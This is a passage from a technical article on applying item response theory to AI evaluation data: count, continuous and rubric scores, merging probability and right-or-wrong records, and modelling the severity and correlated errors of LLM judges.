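The logarithmic model clearly fits better than the Poisson model, but mostly because it has a slope for each task. Tutz also fitted a version with one slope for all four tasks. Its log-likelihood of −2,065.42 implies an AIC of about 4,143, only 12 points better than the Poisson model's. The other 49 points came from letting the tasks differ in spread, which a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson model can also do. Tutz did not fit that model in this comparison, so we can't conclude that the thresholds model is the best replacement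 for the Poisson model.

The splines in the last row are the flexible curves that Tutz also fitted to the political fears. A spline is a smooth curve built by adding up weighted bumps, each covering part of the score range. The curve never decreases if the weights never decrease from left to right. Tutz used six cubic splines, which fitted best even after the AIC's penalty for the extra parameters. The curves were close to the logarithm in the middle range, where most counts lay, and the two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of 0.991, so the logarithm was good enough for ranking people. The difference matters more for estimating the probability of an unusually high count.

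Splines also need more data, which matters when the respondents are a few dozen AI systems. In a small simulation with five count items and 200 respondents, Tutz recovered the parameters of the simpler logarithmic model well when the discriminations were known to be equal, but less accurately when they also had to be estimated.

### Which AI counts suit the model

The fluency tasks have no natural maximum, and everyone gets the same amount of time. The closest AI equivalent would be something like the number of distinct, valid vulnerabilities an agent finds in a codebase within a fixed budget. Many counts in AI evaluations don't have both of these properties.

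The most obvious difference from a Poisson count is that the number of steps has a maximum. On AISI's 32-step attack The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 22, a count of 32 or more has a probability of under 3%. *Poisson counts, Binomial trials, Negative (inverse) binomial trials*, a guide from the makers of the Rasch software Winsteps, reports that most supposed Poisson counts fit the Poisson process poorly, often because of a ceiling, and that a rating scale or partial credit model is usually more useful.

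The logarithmic thresholds model has no cap either, but one is easy to add. At ability 1, the example item (α = 1) has a 31% chance of a count above 32. If the task has only 32 steps, we keep the difficulties up to δ(31) and set δ(32) to infinity. Attempts that would have gone further then count as 32, and the chance of finishing is P(Y > 31), or 32%. Tutz also suggests g(y) = log((1 + y)/(k − y)) for counts with a maximum of k. This function rises steeply near both ends, whereas the logarithm flattens towards the top.

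A count of successes in repeated attempts at one task is also capped, but the binomial distribution is the natural choice for it if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each attempt follows a Rasch model, the odds of r successes rather than r − 1 are e^(θ − δ) · (m − r + 1)/r, where m is the number of attempts. This is again a partial credit model, so the thresholds model can only approximate it.

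Unequal budgets cause a different problem. If an agent found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, a budget t times as large would multiply its expected count by t. In Rasch's model this gives

μ = t · e^(θ − δ) = e^(θ − (δ − log t)),

so doubling the budget would lower the difficulty by log 2, or 0.69. But an agent that has found the easy vulnerabilities, or is stuck in a loop, doesn't keep finding new ones at the same rate. Tutz describes an extension of the thresholds model that could estimate the effect instead of assuming it. It adds a term γx to the ability, where x is something known about the respondent, such as the logarithm of its token budget. To estimate γ, one needs runs of the same system with several budgets, because otherwise a large budget looks just like a high ability. It is simpler to give every respondent the same budget on an item, or to treat one system with two budgets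 as two respondents.

When an agent must complete the steps of an attack in order, the sequential model is a serious alternative to a thresholds model. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, and a respondent with ability θ passes each with probability F(θ + 3), where F is logistic. At ability 0, it passes each step with probability 95.3% and finishes the attack with probability 21%. At ability 1, those probabilities are 98.2% and 56%. The log-odds of passing the first step therefore rise by 1 and those of finishing by 1.56, whereas in a thresholds model both would have to rise by the same amount.

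Comparing a weaker and a stronger system at an early and a late step would show which model is right, given enough attempts. Ten per system are far too few, because the log-odds estimated from 3 successes in 10 have a standard error of about 0.7.

A logarithmic difficulty function can also fit poorly when one step is very hard. Many attempts will end just before that step, so one count becomes much more common than its neighbours. To model this, the difficulties on either side of that count must be far apart, but the gaps in a logarithmic function shrink smoothly, so it can't produce a wide one at, say, step 16. Separate difficulties for all 32 steps could, but estimating them takes many more attempts. A compromise is to group the steps into a few stages that end at the known obstacles, and to use the graded response or sequential model for the stages.

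### Linear, logarithmic and inverse-F functions for continuous scores

For a continuous score with δ(y) = δ_0 + δ_1 · g(y), the choice of g determines which values are possible. The table shows the usual choices of g when F is symmetric.

| Possible scores | g(y) | Median score at ability θ |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | y | (θ − δ_0)/δ_1 |
| Positive numbers | log y | e^((θ − δ_0)/δ_1) |
| Between 0 and 1 | F⁻¹(y) | F((θ − δ_0)/δ_1) |

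With a linear difficulty function, the scores have the same distribution as the noise, shifted and stretched. If F is normal, the scores are normally distributed, with a mean that rises linearly with ability and a variance that doesn't depend on ability. This is close to classical test theory, the older approach that splits an observed score into a true score and an error. Tutz and Jordan prove that every thresholds model for continuous scores implies such a split, with the true score defined as the expected score at the respondent's ability. But only the linear model makes the true scores on different items linear functions of each other, as the usual single-factor version of classical test theory requires.

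Their proofs also show when adding up raw scores is reasonable. If all items have linear difficulty functions with the same slope, the difference between two respondents' average scores is an unbiased estimate of their difference in ability (up to the choice of unit). If the discriminations are also equal, all items have the same error variance. These are strong conditions, and Tutz decisively rejected equal slopes for ratings of 194 children's self-regulation (likelihood ratio statistic 108.34 on 5 degrees of freedom).

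Linear difficulty functions suit rubric percentages badly. In the earlier example, with δ(y) = 2y − 1, logistic F and α = 1, an ability of 0.5 gives a 38% chance of a score above 100% and an 18% chance of a score below zero, so more than half of the probability falls on impossible scores.

The logarithm solves this problem for scores that only have to be positive, such as completion times. Tutz and Jordan used it for the times that 121 people took to solve ten mental rotation tasks. If F is normal, the times have a lognormal distribution. If all items also share one slope, the model reduces to Wim van der Linden's established response-time model. Separate slopes fitted the data better (32.49 on 9 degrees of freedom). A higher θ means a longer time in this model, so an evaluator who counts speed as ability must reverse the sign of θ.

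The inverse-F function keeps scores between 0 and 1. If F is logistic, F⁻¹(y) is the log-odds log(y/(1 − y)). With δ_0 = 0 and δ_1 = 1, the median scores at abilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so equal gains in ability produce ever smaller gains in score. Tutz and Jordan fitted this function, rescaled to run from 1 to 7, to other ratings from the same 194 children, each the average of five raters' marks on that scale. With normal F and separate discriminations, the log-likelihood was −516 for the log-odds function, −554 for the linear function and −645 for the logarithm. A skewed F, based on the Gumbel distribution, raised the log-odds function's log-likelihood to −497. With a skewed F, though, δ(y) is no longer the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of scoring above y.

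These models also change how scores should be combined. Tutz and Jordan show that the sum of the transformed scores δ(Y), rather than the sum of the raw scores, rises linearly with ability. With normal F and equal discriminations, the best-fitting ability is the average of the transformed scores. Suppose two items both have δ(y) = F⁻¹(y). Respondent A scores 50% and 99%, and respondent B scores 75% on both. Their raw averages are almost the same, but A's ability estimate is 1.16 and B's is 0.67. If A's better score had been 99.9%, its estimate would have been 1.55.

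Tutz and Jordan warn that one extreme score could have a large effect on an ability estimate. This is because, with normal F, a continuous score has item information α² at every ability, so under the model the item never becomes too easy or too hard to be useful. That holds only if the difference between 99% and 99.9% reflects ability. For a rubric score, it may reflect one minor criterion or one mistake by the judge.

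### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

A perfect score causes a worse problem because F⁻¹(1) is infinite. The inverse-F function assigns zero probability to scores of exactly 0 or 1, but AI evaluations often produce them, for instance when an answer meets every criterion of a short rubric. Replacing 1 with 0.99 or 0.999 avoids the infinity, but the ability estimate then depends on the replacement chosen, as the example shows.

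One remedy is to divide the score into ordered categories, such as exactly 0, above 0 up to 0.5, above 0.5 but below 1, and exactly 1. The graded response model then has three difficulties for the item. A thresholds model still holds after any such division, so the ability scale stays the same, but differences within a category are lost.

Another remedy is to keep the continuous score and choose a difficulty function that stays finite at both ends, such as the linear function. If we record everything above 1 as 1 and everything below 0 as 0, the 38% and 18% chances of impossible scores in the earlier example become the chances of a perfect score and a zero. The likelihood then uses these probabilities for scores at the ends and the density for scores in between. We should check the predicted proportions of zeros and perfect scores against the data.

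Beta models take the older route of choosing a distribution. The beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and its density can be a hump, a slope or a U. A typical beta item response model sets the expected score to

μ = F(α(θ − δ)), with logistic F,

and gives the score a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a larger φ means less noise. Takayama and Shimizu mention a recent example, Beta-IRT, which uses the probabilities that language models assign to answers and the share of attempts they pass. Each item needs just one difficulty, but this number has a different meaning from δ(y). It is the ability at which the expected score is one half. The beta distribution also can't produce scores of exactly 0 or 1, and a pass mark such as 70% does not turn a beta item into a two-parameter logistic one. Some adaptive tests use yet another distribution, a normal one whose variance changes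 with the expected score.

Fractional-response estimation, which comes from econometrics, avoids choosing a distribution by modelling only the expected score. It uses the same formula for μ and looks for the parameters that maximise the sum of

q · log μ + (1 − q) · log(1 − μ)

over all scores q. For a pass or a fail (q = 1 or q = 0) this is the ordinary log-likelihood of the binary model. For a score in between it is not the log-likelihood of anything, but it still works. Its slope with respect to α(θ − δ) is q − μ, which averages out to zero at the true parameters as long as the formula for the expected score is right. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 cause no difficulty in the formula. The drawback is that an expected score does not determine a distribution. The method cannot give the chance of scoring above 70%, and standard errors must come from the observed scatter of the scores instead of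 from the likelihood.

### Joining probabilities and right-or-wrong answers

Takayama and Shimizu (November 2026) use fractional-response estimation to fit one model to two kinds of record from multiple-choice tests. The record is the probability a language model assigns to the correct option where that is available, and otherwise only whether its answer was right or wrong. Many reasoning models have only right-or-wrong records because they write out a chain of thought before they answer, so there is no single next-word probability to use.

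The method assumes that right-or-wrong and fractional scores have the same expected value, μ, for a given respondent and item, so their contributions to the criterion can be added. If a respondent has several scores on an item, the criterion depends only on their sum and their number. The program improves the abilities with the items fixed, then the items with the abilities fixed, and repeats this until the estimates settle. It is not guaranteed to find the best overall solution. The standard errors for items allow for dependence among a respondent's scores but assume that different respondents are independent, which may not be true of related language models.

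Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on simulated respondents and items, usually with 100 of each and five repeated scores per respondent-item pair. They drew the fractional scores from a beta distribution with less variance than pass/fail scores. Some reduction in variance is guaranteed, because a score between 0 and 1 with mean μ can never have a variance above μ(1 − μ), the variance of a pass/fail score with the same mean. But they chose the size of the reduction, guided by earlier measurements of how much models' reported probabilities fluctuate.

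As expected, fractional scores alone gave the most accurate estimates and binary scores alone the least accurate. Errors in the item parameter estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents for both kinds of score. Starting from 100 respondents with binary scores, adding 50 with fractional scores improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding 100 with binary scores.

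In the reverse experiment, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 respondents with fractional scores and added some with binary scores. The item estimates at first got worse. Adding data can worsen the estimates because the method gives every score the same weight, however noisy it is. They leave the obvious improvement, giving noisier scores less weight, for future work.

These simulations assume that the two kinds of score have the same expected value, so they can't show whether real records do too. To test this, Takayama and Shimizu used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They took probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers from Stanford's HELM project, and fitted a separate model for each subject. The combined data cover 6,544 language models, with 6,465 only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both.

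The 22 shared models each have two sets of scores on the same questions. With the item parameters held fixed, the HELM answers tended to give these models higher ability estimates than the Open LLM Leaderboard's probabilities did. Suppose a model assigns 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of the other three. Its fractional score is 0.4, but if it always picks its most probable option, it answers correctly every time. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities into answers this way, accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The remaining gap varied in size and even in direction across individual models and subjects. The two projects also used different prompts and perhaps different versions of some models.

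So the assumption of equal expected values failed for these records, and the thresholds model suggests why. An answer chosen this way is closer to an indicator of whether the correct option's probability has passed a threshold than to a random draw that is correct with probability 0.4. With four options, the correct one is always chosen if its probability is above one half and never chosen if it is below one quarter. One could therefore treat the HELM answer as a binary item with a difficulty between δ(0.25) and δ(0.5). This would be an approximation, because the exact difficulty depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong options.

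Combining the records did not make the ability estimates for the shared models more precise either. Their typical standard error was 0.126 with probabilities alone, 0.502 with HELM answers alone and 0.175 with both. Allowing for uncertainty in the item parameters raised the last figure to 0.239. The benefit of the method was that it placed models that had only answers available, such as GPT-4 Turbo, on the same scale as thousands of others.

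Some items in the fit also have no usable difficulty. For 3,697 of the 14,042 questions, about a quarter, the estimated discrimination was zero, which leaves the difficulty undefined. The method doesn't allow negative discriminations, so this group may include questions on which stronger models did worse. Zero discrimination was especially common in some mathematics subjects. It occurred in 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions, against 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. When the discrimination is close to zero but not exactly zero, a small change in the data can change the difficulty a lot, because the difficulty is a ratio with a tiny denominator.

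A single ability also described some subjects much better than others. Takayama and Shimizu analyzed the correlations between questions and found that one common component explained 64% of the variance in high school psychology, where it was almost 13 times as large as the next component. In abstract algebra it explained 26% and was only 1.7 times as large.

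## Ordinal ratings from AI judges and rubrics

The models so far have two parts, a respondent and an item. When a language model grades the answers, the score also depends on that judge. An item response model can treat the judge as the item and estimate the quality of each answer, or it can add the judge as a third part.

### The judge in place of the item

Suppose several judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5. In the graded response model, let θ be the quality of an answer instead of the ability of a respondent, and give each judge j its own difficulty function and discrimination:

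P(rating by judge j > y) = F(α_j(θ − δ_j(y))).

A lenient judge has low difficulties, and a reliable judge has a high α. Suppose F is logistic, two judges both have α = 1, and the difficulty for ratings above 3 is 0 for the first judge and 1 for the second. An answer of quality 0.5 then has a 62% chance of a 4 or 5 from the first judge and a 38% chance from the second. A 4 from the stricter judge is therefore better evidence of quality. If a judge's α is close to zero, its ratings barely depend on quality.

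In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied this model to one judge at a time. The items were four versions of the judging prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They tested seven language models as judges of summaries, dialogue, assistant responses and images.

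They checked each judge's marginal reliability and prompt consistency. Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and they wanted it to be at least 0.7. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same rating changes between versions of the prompt. They wanted the standard deviation of this spread across the four versions to be at most 10% of its mean.

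No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its prompt variation for coherence was 29%. More detailed instructions often helped. For the naturalness of dialogue, they cut GPT-4o's variation from 28% to 10%, and also asking the model to reason step by step cut the variation to 1%. Replacing the three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point scale raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

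If a new prompt lowered every rating by one point, the consistency measure would not change, because the same answers would still share a rating, but the fitted thresholds would show the shift. Reliability measures only whether a judge agrees with itself, because all four "items" are the same model. The judges of images had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, but their ratings barely correlated with human ratings.

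### Weighting several judges

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the graded response model to combine ratings from several judges without human labels. It estimates the quality of every answer and the parameters of every judge together, using the same alternating procedure as in marginal maximum likelihood. A judge's weight in the quality estimate is roughly proportional to α² times a factor that is large when the answer lies near the judge's thresholds. When judges rate an answer on several dimensions, such as coherence and relevance, the method also estimates how those dimensions correlate and uses the ratings on each to improve the estimates for the others.

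The Dawid–Skene method estimates the probability that a judge gives each rating to an answer, given the answer's true grade. On a five-point scale, this takes 20 free probabilities per judge. The graded response model uses the order of the ratings, so it needs only four thresholds and a discrimination per judge, which helps when there are few answers.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and compared the combined scores with human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for samples of 50 answers from three benchmarks, which cover summaries, dialogue and translations.

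| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Judge thresholds only | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.445 |
| Thresholds and discriminations | 0.540 | 0.723 | 0.450 |
| Also correlations between dimensions | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |
| Average without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.452 |

The full model beat the plain average in nearly every panel, but the gains were small, and dropping the judge that agreed least with the others produced much of the same improvement. Thresholds alone barely helped, as expected when every judge rates every answer, because a strict judge then lowers all the averages by a similar amount and leaves the ranking mostly intact.

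Thresholds matter more when different judges rate different answers. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,068 claims from AI-generated answers on a scale from 1 to 5 for the harm each could cause if wrong. Three annotators from a larger group rated each claim, so its average rating depended partly on which three they were. Agreement was modest (Krippendorff's α of 0.467, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

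Kartáč and colleagues fitted a partial credit model with separate thresholds for each annotator. The annotators had similar overall severity but placed their thresholds quite differently, and one annotator's thresholds were out of order. To combine the ratings, they averaged the thresholds to model a typical annotator and calculated that annotator's expected rating for each claim. A claim with an even chance of being rated 4 or higher has an expected rating of 3.43, so they used 3.43 rather than 4 as the human cut-off for high risk.

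They conclude that the annotators used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. The different thresholds support the claim that the annotators used the scale differently. It is less certain that they used it consistently, because the model gives all annotators the same discrimination and so has no parameter for one who is less reliable.

### Rubric criteria or their total

A rubric replaces one rating with many yes-or-no verdicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* treats every criterion as a binary item and trains a language model using the estimated quality of the answer as the reward, instead of the usual total number of points. Each prompt has its own rubric, so a neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text. The predicted difficulties had rank correlations of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed ones.

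Two answers with the same total can get different quality estimates if the criteria differ in discrimination. With normal F, but not logistic F, this can also happen when the criteria have equal discrimination. For example, suppose three criteria have equal discrimination and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Under normal F, the best-fitting quality is 0.61 for an answer that passes only the two easier criteria and 0.36 for one that passes only the two harder ones.

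The paper uses normal F partly to break such ties. With equal discriminations, normal F separated 83% of tied pairs on a medical dataset and 39% on a science dataset, while logistic F separated none. But few datasets could show which curve is right, so a difference in rewards that comes only from this choice is weak evidence that one answer is better.

Under the Rasch model, replacing the separate verdicts with their total loses no information about an answer's quality, because the total is sufficient. The total does lose information when the criteria differ in discrimination, α. For example, if a rubric has four criteria of difficulty 0, two with α = 2 and two with α = 0.5, then for an answer of quality 0 the separate verdicts have information 2.125 and the total has 1.56, or 74% as much.

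On real rubrics the loss appears smaller. The paper hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Within a single criterion, the item response model ranked a passing answer above a failing one 65.8% of the time, the same rate as the plain average of the other verdicts. Across different criteria, the model ranked verdicts correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the average. Fixing all discriminations at 1 still gave 79.4%, so nearly all of that advantage came from estimating how hard each criterion was.

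The training results are also mixed. Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when the reward was the estimated quality than when it was points. The difference was −0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had a single training run.

Modelling the criteria separately also requires local independence, which overlapping criteria violate. If two criteria always receive the same verdict, treating them as separate items in a Rasch model gives up to 0.5 of information, when the pair provides at most 0.25. In the paper's test for leftover dependence, pairs of criteria with the most similar wording exceeded the rate expected by chance by 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points, while pairs with the least similar wording stayed within 0.7 points of it.

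The judging procedure can itself add dependence between sub-scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that when a judge gives all of an essay's sub-scores in one call, a general impression affects all of them. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved this effect.

Modelling a rubric's total score as one graded item doesn't require the criteria to be independent, because the model estimates its thresholds from the totals themselves. A duplicated criterion still counts twice, however. The total seems safer for a rubric with overlapping criteria and few respondents. Separate items are more useful when the criteria are distinct, or when a judge has checked only some of them and the totals are not comparable.

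### When a grader's thresholds move

A single sentence in an AI judge's prompt can change its thresholds. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had also graded each student, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. With a neutral prompt, all 17 open-weight models had average errors below 8 points, the study's limit for usable grading.

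Habibullah and colleagues then told the models to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "never give partial credit" for tasks that did not run correctly. This strict preamble pushed 14 of the 17 models out of the usable range, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also became stricter but stayed within the range. The sentence on partial credit was enough by itself to make two of three models stop grading, while changing only the adjective in the preamble moved the average error by about 1 to 2 points, so the harsh tone was not the cause.

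On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten models worse and seven better. Most models had been too generous on this exam, so extra severity cancelled part of their error. We therefore need the signed difference from the human marks, rather than an average error, to tell whether a judge has become stricter.

Severity also changes when the prompt stays the same. Sunkavalli compared 12 AI judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays with scores from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Switching to another version of the same model shifted scores by up to 133 points.

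To see what this does to item difficulties, write λ for a judge's severity and add it to the thresholds model:

P(Y > y) = F(α(θ − δ(y) − λ)).

For the earlier item with difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2, a respondent with ability 0.5 has an expected grade of 2.00 when λ = 0 and 1.26 when λ = 1. The second grade is the same as if a neutral judge had graded an item whose difficulties were all one unit higher. A model without λ can only estimate the sum δ(y) + λ. If the strict judge grades only this item, the item looks harder. If it grades every answer from one respondent, that respondent looks weaker. If an evaluator switches to the strict judge halfway through the year, the newer AI systems seem to have declined.

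Educational testing has long used such a three-part model, the many-facet Rasch model. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) writes it, the log-odds of category k against category k − 1 are

θ − δ − λ − τ_k,

where δ is the item's difficulty and τ_k is the threshold for category k. Like the partial credit model, it compares neighbouring categories, so it lies outside the thresholds class, but it separates severity from difficulty in the same way.

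A term for judge severity is useful only if the data can separate it from the model's other terms. If each item has its own judge, adding 1 to a judge's severity and subtracting 1 from its item's difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. Some answers therefore need scores from more than one judge, and the severity of one judge, or of the human standard, must be fixed at zero. The overlap can be small. Sunkavalli recommends calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 essays with human scores, and found that rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. In a simulated year-on-year comparison, calibration reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1.

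A single severity per judge is often too simple. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each social media comment in a set, to measure how hateful the comments were. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human. But when they added a correction for each pair of model and question, 30 of the 90 were significant. The models were generally readier than expected to call a comment hate speech, and more reluctant to say that it dehumanised people or called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly stricter.

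The strict preamble had equally uneven effects. Habibullah and colleagues classified 19 strict runs. Nine were severe throughout, which a larger λ could describe. Five gave zeros on one question while still awarding marks on another, so they need a separate correction for each question. The other five tended to give zero to whole submissions. If a judge gives everyone zero, the best-fitting λ is infinite and the scores contain no information about the students, so the remedy is to replace or retrain the judge. Fine-tuning five small models on about 3,900 human-graded examples almost eliminated their sensitivity to harsh preambles.

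### Judges that make the same mistakes

All these models assume that judges' errors are independent once ability or quality is known. In the three-part model, this assumption fails whenever several judges rate the same answer, because an unusually good answer raises all of its ratings. Hierarchical rater models instead give each answer its own quality, which depends on the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty, and let the ratings depend on that quality. Estimating the respondent's ability with more certainty then requires more answers, since more judges only make each answer's quality more certain.

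Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Language models learn from much of the same text, and they may be wrong about the same answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with average error correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

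k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which gives 2.18 for Kohli's nine. However many judges one adds at that correlation, the number never exceeds 2.6. Treating the nine as independent would make the standard error of their average about half its true size.

Question difficulty explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. Some of the shared errors may occur because the judges consistently read ambiguous sentences differently from most people. But the judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on a different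 test, in which they chose the better of two responses.

Weighting judges by reliability estimated from their agreement can make the combined score less accurate than a plain average. Suppose judges A, B and C are equally good, and each one's ratings correlate at 0.63 with true quality. A and B also share some errors, so their ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other but only at 0.4 with C's. A simple linear model that assumes one quality and independent errors will estimate correlations with quality of 0.89 for A and B and 0.45 for C, and so give A and B each eight times C's weight. The weighted score correlates at 0.69 with true quality, compared with 0.76 for the plain average.

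Ahn checked for this problem by looking at panels with two judges from the same model family, and AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of them. This supports AGORA's ranking on those benchmarks, but it is a weak test of independence because judges from different families can also make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Choosing one judge per company would not have solved the problem. The reweighting methods Kohli tried did not solve it either, and the best stable one closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

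The judges' ratings also may not reveal an error that all the judges share. If they all overrate confident answers, the item response model's quality estimates can partly reflect confidence, and the remaining errors may look independent. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the ratings that 17 language models gave 1,600 summaries, and another to the ratings of eight people. The quality estimates from the language models' ratings had a reliability of 0.95, but their correlation with the human estimates was 0.37. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap, since the correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven larger models. Even when no AI system is trying to exploit its judges, a reliability of 0.95 is very little evidence that a panel measures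 what people mean by quality. Checking that requires human ratings of some of the same answers.

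## Combining formats, and what "distribution-free" means

Suppose an AI system takes four items in different formats. It passes a hacking task, gets a grade of 3 out of 4 on a question, finds 7 vulnerabilities in a codebase and earns 60% of the points on a rubric. In the thresholds model, each item has its own difficulty function, but the same θ appears in all four equations.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let F be logistic and α = 1 for every item. The hacking task has difficulty 1, and the question has difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2. The count has δ(y) = −2 + log(1 + y), and the rubric has δ(y) = log(y/(1 − y)). Each score places the system between the hardest threshold it passed and the easiest one it missed.

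| Item | Score | Hardest threshold passed (a) | Easiest threshold missed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking task | pass | 1 | none |
| Graded question | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities | 7 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Rubric | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The probability of a score is F(θ − a) − F(θ − b). For the rubric, a and b coincide and a density takes the place of the difference. In every case, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is

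1 − F(θ − a) − F(θ − b),

where the last term is zero if the system missed no threshold. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the four slopes add up to zero, which is 0.99. There the pass and the grade pull the estimate up, with slopes of 0.50 and 0.24, while the count and the percentage pull it down, with slopes of −0.45 and −0.28.

### Joint fitting and linking

The older approach fits each format separately and then links the scales. Tutz lists several linking methods for tests that combine multiple-choice questions with written answers. One of them, mean/sigma linking, matches the mean and standard deviation of the difficulties of items that appear on both scales. If three shared items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1 on one scale and 0, 2 and 4 on the other, doubling a value on the first scale and adding 2 converts it to the second, so an ability of 0.5 becomes 3. A joint fit of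 the thresholds model needs no conversion because it estimates all the items on one scale.

*Sparse Bayesian Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (2023) also allows a joint fit, by giving continuous, binary and ordinal items separate response models that share the same latent traits. It proves that sampling from the distribution of those traits, given the scores, remains practical with mixed formats. The drawback of this approach, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, is that each non-binary format usually needs its own assumptions about the distribution and variance of its scores. In the thresholds model, the choice of difficulty function replaces those assumptions.

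A joint fit still needs respondents or items that connect the formats. If one group of systems takes only pass-or-fail tasks and another takes only rubric items, adding 1 to the second group's abilities and to its items' difficulties leaves every probability unchanged. Marginal maximum likelihood can hide this missing connection, because a model fitted with one ability distribution for all respondents assumes that the two groups are equally able on average.

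### Tutz's recoded items

Tutz demonstrated mixed formats on two of the data sets from earlier sections. The first contains ratings of 194 children's self-regulation on six items, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Tutz grouped the ratings on items 1 and 5 into three categories (up to 4, above 4 up to 6, and above 6), left the other four items unchanged, and refitted the model with linear difficulty functions. The difficulty functions of the four unchanged items barely changed.

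The second data set was the verbal fluency test. Tutz cut the counts of words beginning with f and with s at 9 and 14, and kept the counts for animals and supermarket items. For the two unchanged tasks, the curves giving the chance of exceeding each count again looked very similar to the originals. Tutz compared the curves in plots and did not measure how much they had changed.

If the thresholds model holds for the original scores, the theorem about cutting scores into categories predicts both this result and the recoded items' thresholds. In the original fit, item 1 had δ(y) = −6.30 + 1.19y, so its two new difficulties should be close to −1.53 and 0.86. Checking those numbers would be a stricter test than checking the items whose data stayed the same.

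Both demonstrations created their mixed formats by recoding existing scores. The recoded scores came from the same children, raters and occasion as the originals, so they measured the same thing in less detail. In an AI evaluation, pass-or-fail results might come from hidden tests, counts from log files and rubric scores from an AI judge, so the scores could reflect different abilities and contain different errors.

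The MMLU records are closer to a real test because HELM collected its answers separately from the leaderboard's probabilities. In these records, the two formats did not fully agree. Takayama and Shimizu say a more direct check would take both kinds of score from the same fixed model versions, with matched prompts and sampling conditions.

### When one format dominates

Finely scored items can dominate a joint estimate of ability. For a continuous item with logistic F, the slope of the log-likelihood is α(1 − 2F(α(θ − δ(Y)))). The item information is the variance of this slope at the respondent's true ability. There, the F term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the information is α²/3. A binary item gives at most α²/4.

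With equal discriminations, then, fine scoring adds little when an item's difficulty matches the respondent's ability. The five-grade question above gives information of 0.319 at ability 0.5, compared with 0.333 for a continuous score. Fine scoring helps much more when difficulty and ability are far apart. The continuous item gives about 3 times as much information as a Rasch item when the difficulty is two units from the respondent's ability, and about 19 times as much when it is four units away.

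How much information an item gives about ability depends more on its discrimination than on how finely it is scored. A rubric percentage with α = 3 gives as much information as 12 Rasch items whose difficulties all equal the respondent's ability. In an evaluation with ten pass-or-fail tasks and one such rubric, the ability estimate therefore depends mostly on the rubric. That is reasonable if the percentage is a precise measure of what the tasks share. But if one judge scores several rubrics, its scoring habits make those scores correlate, which may inflate the rubrics' estimated discriminations.

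The choice of F also affects how much one extreme score can move the ability estimate. With logistic F, a single score's slope lies between −α and α, but with normal F it has no limit. Suppose a respondent takes five continuous items, all with α = 1 and δ(y) = log(y/(1 − y)), and scores 50% on four of them. The table gives the estimate for two possible scores on the fifth.

| Fifth score | Normal F | Logistic F |
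|---|---|---|
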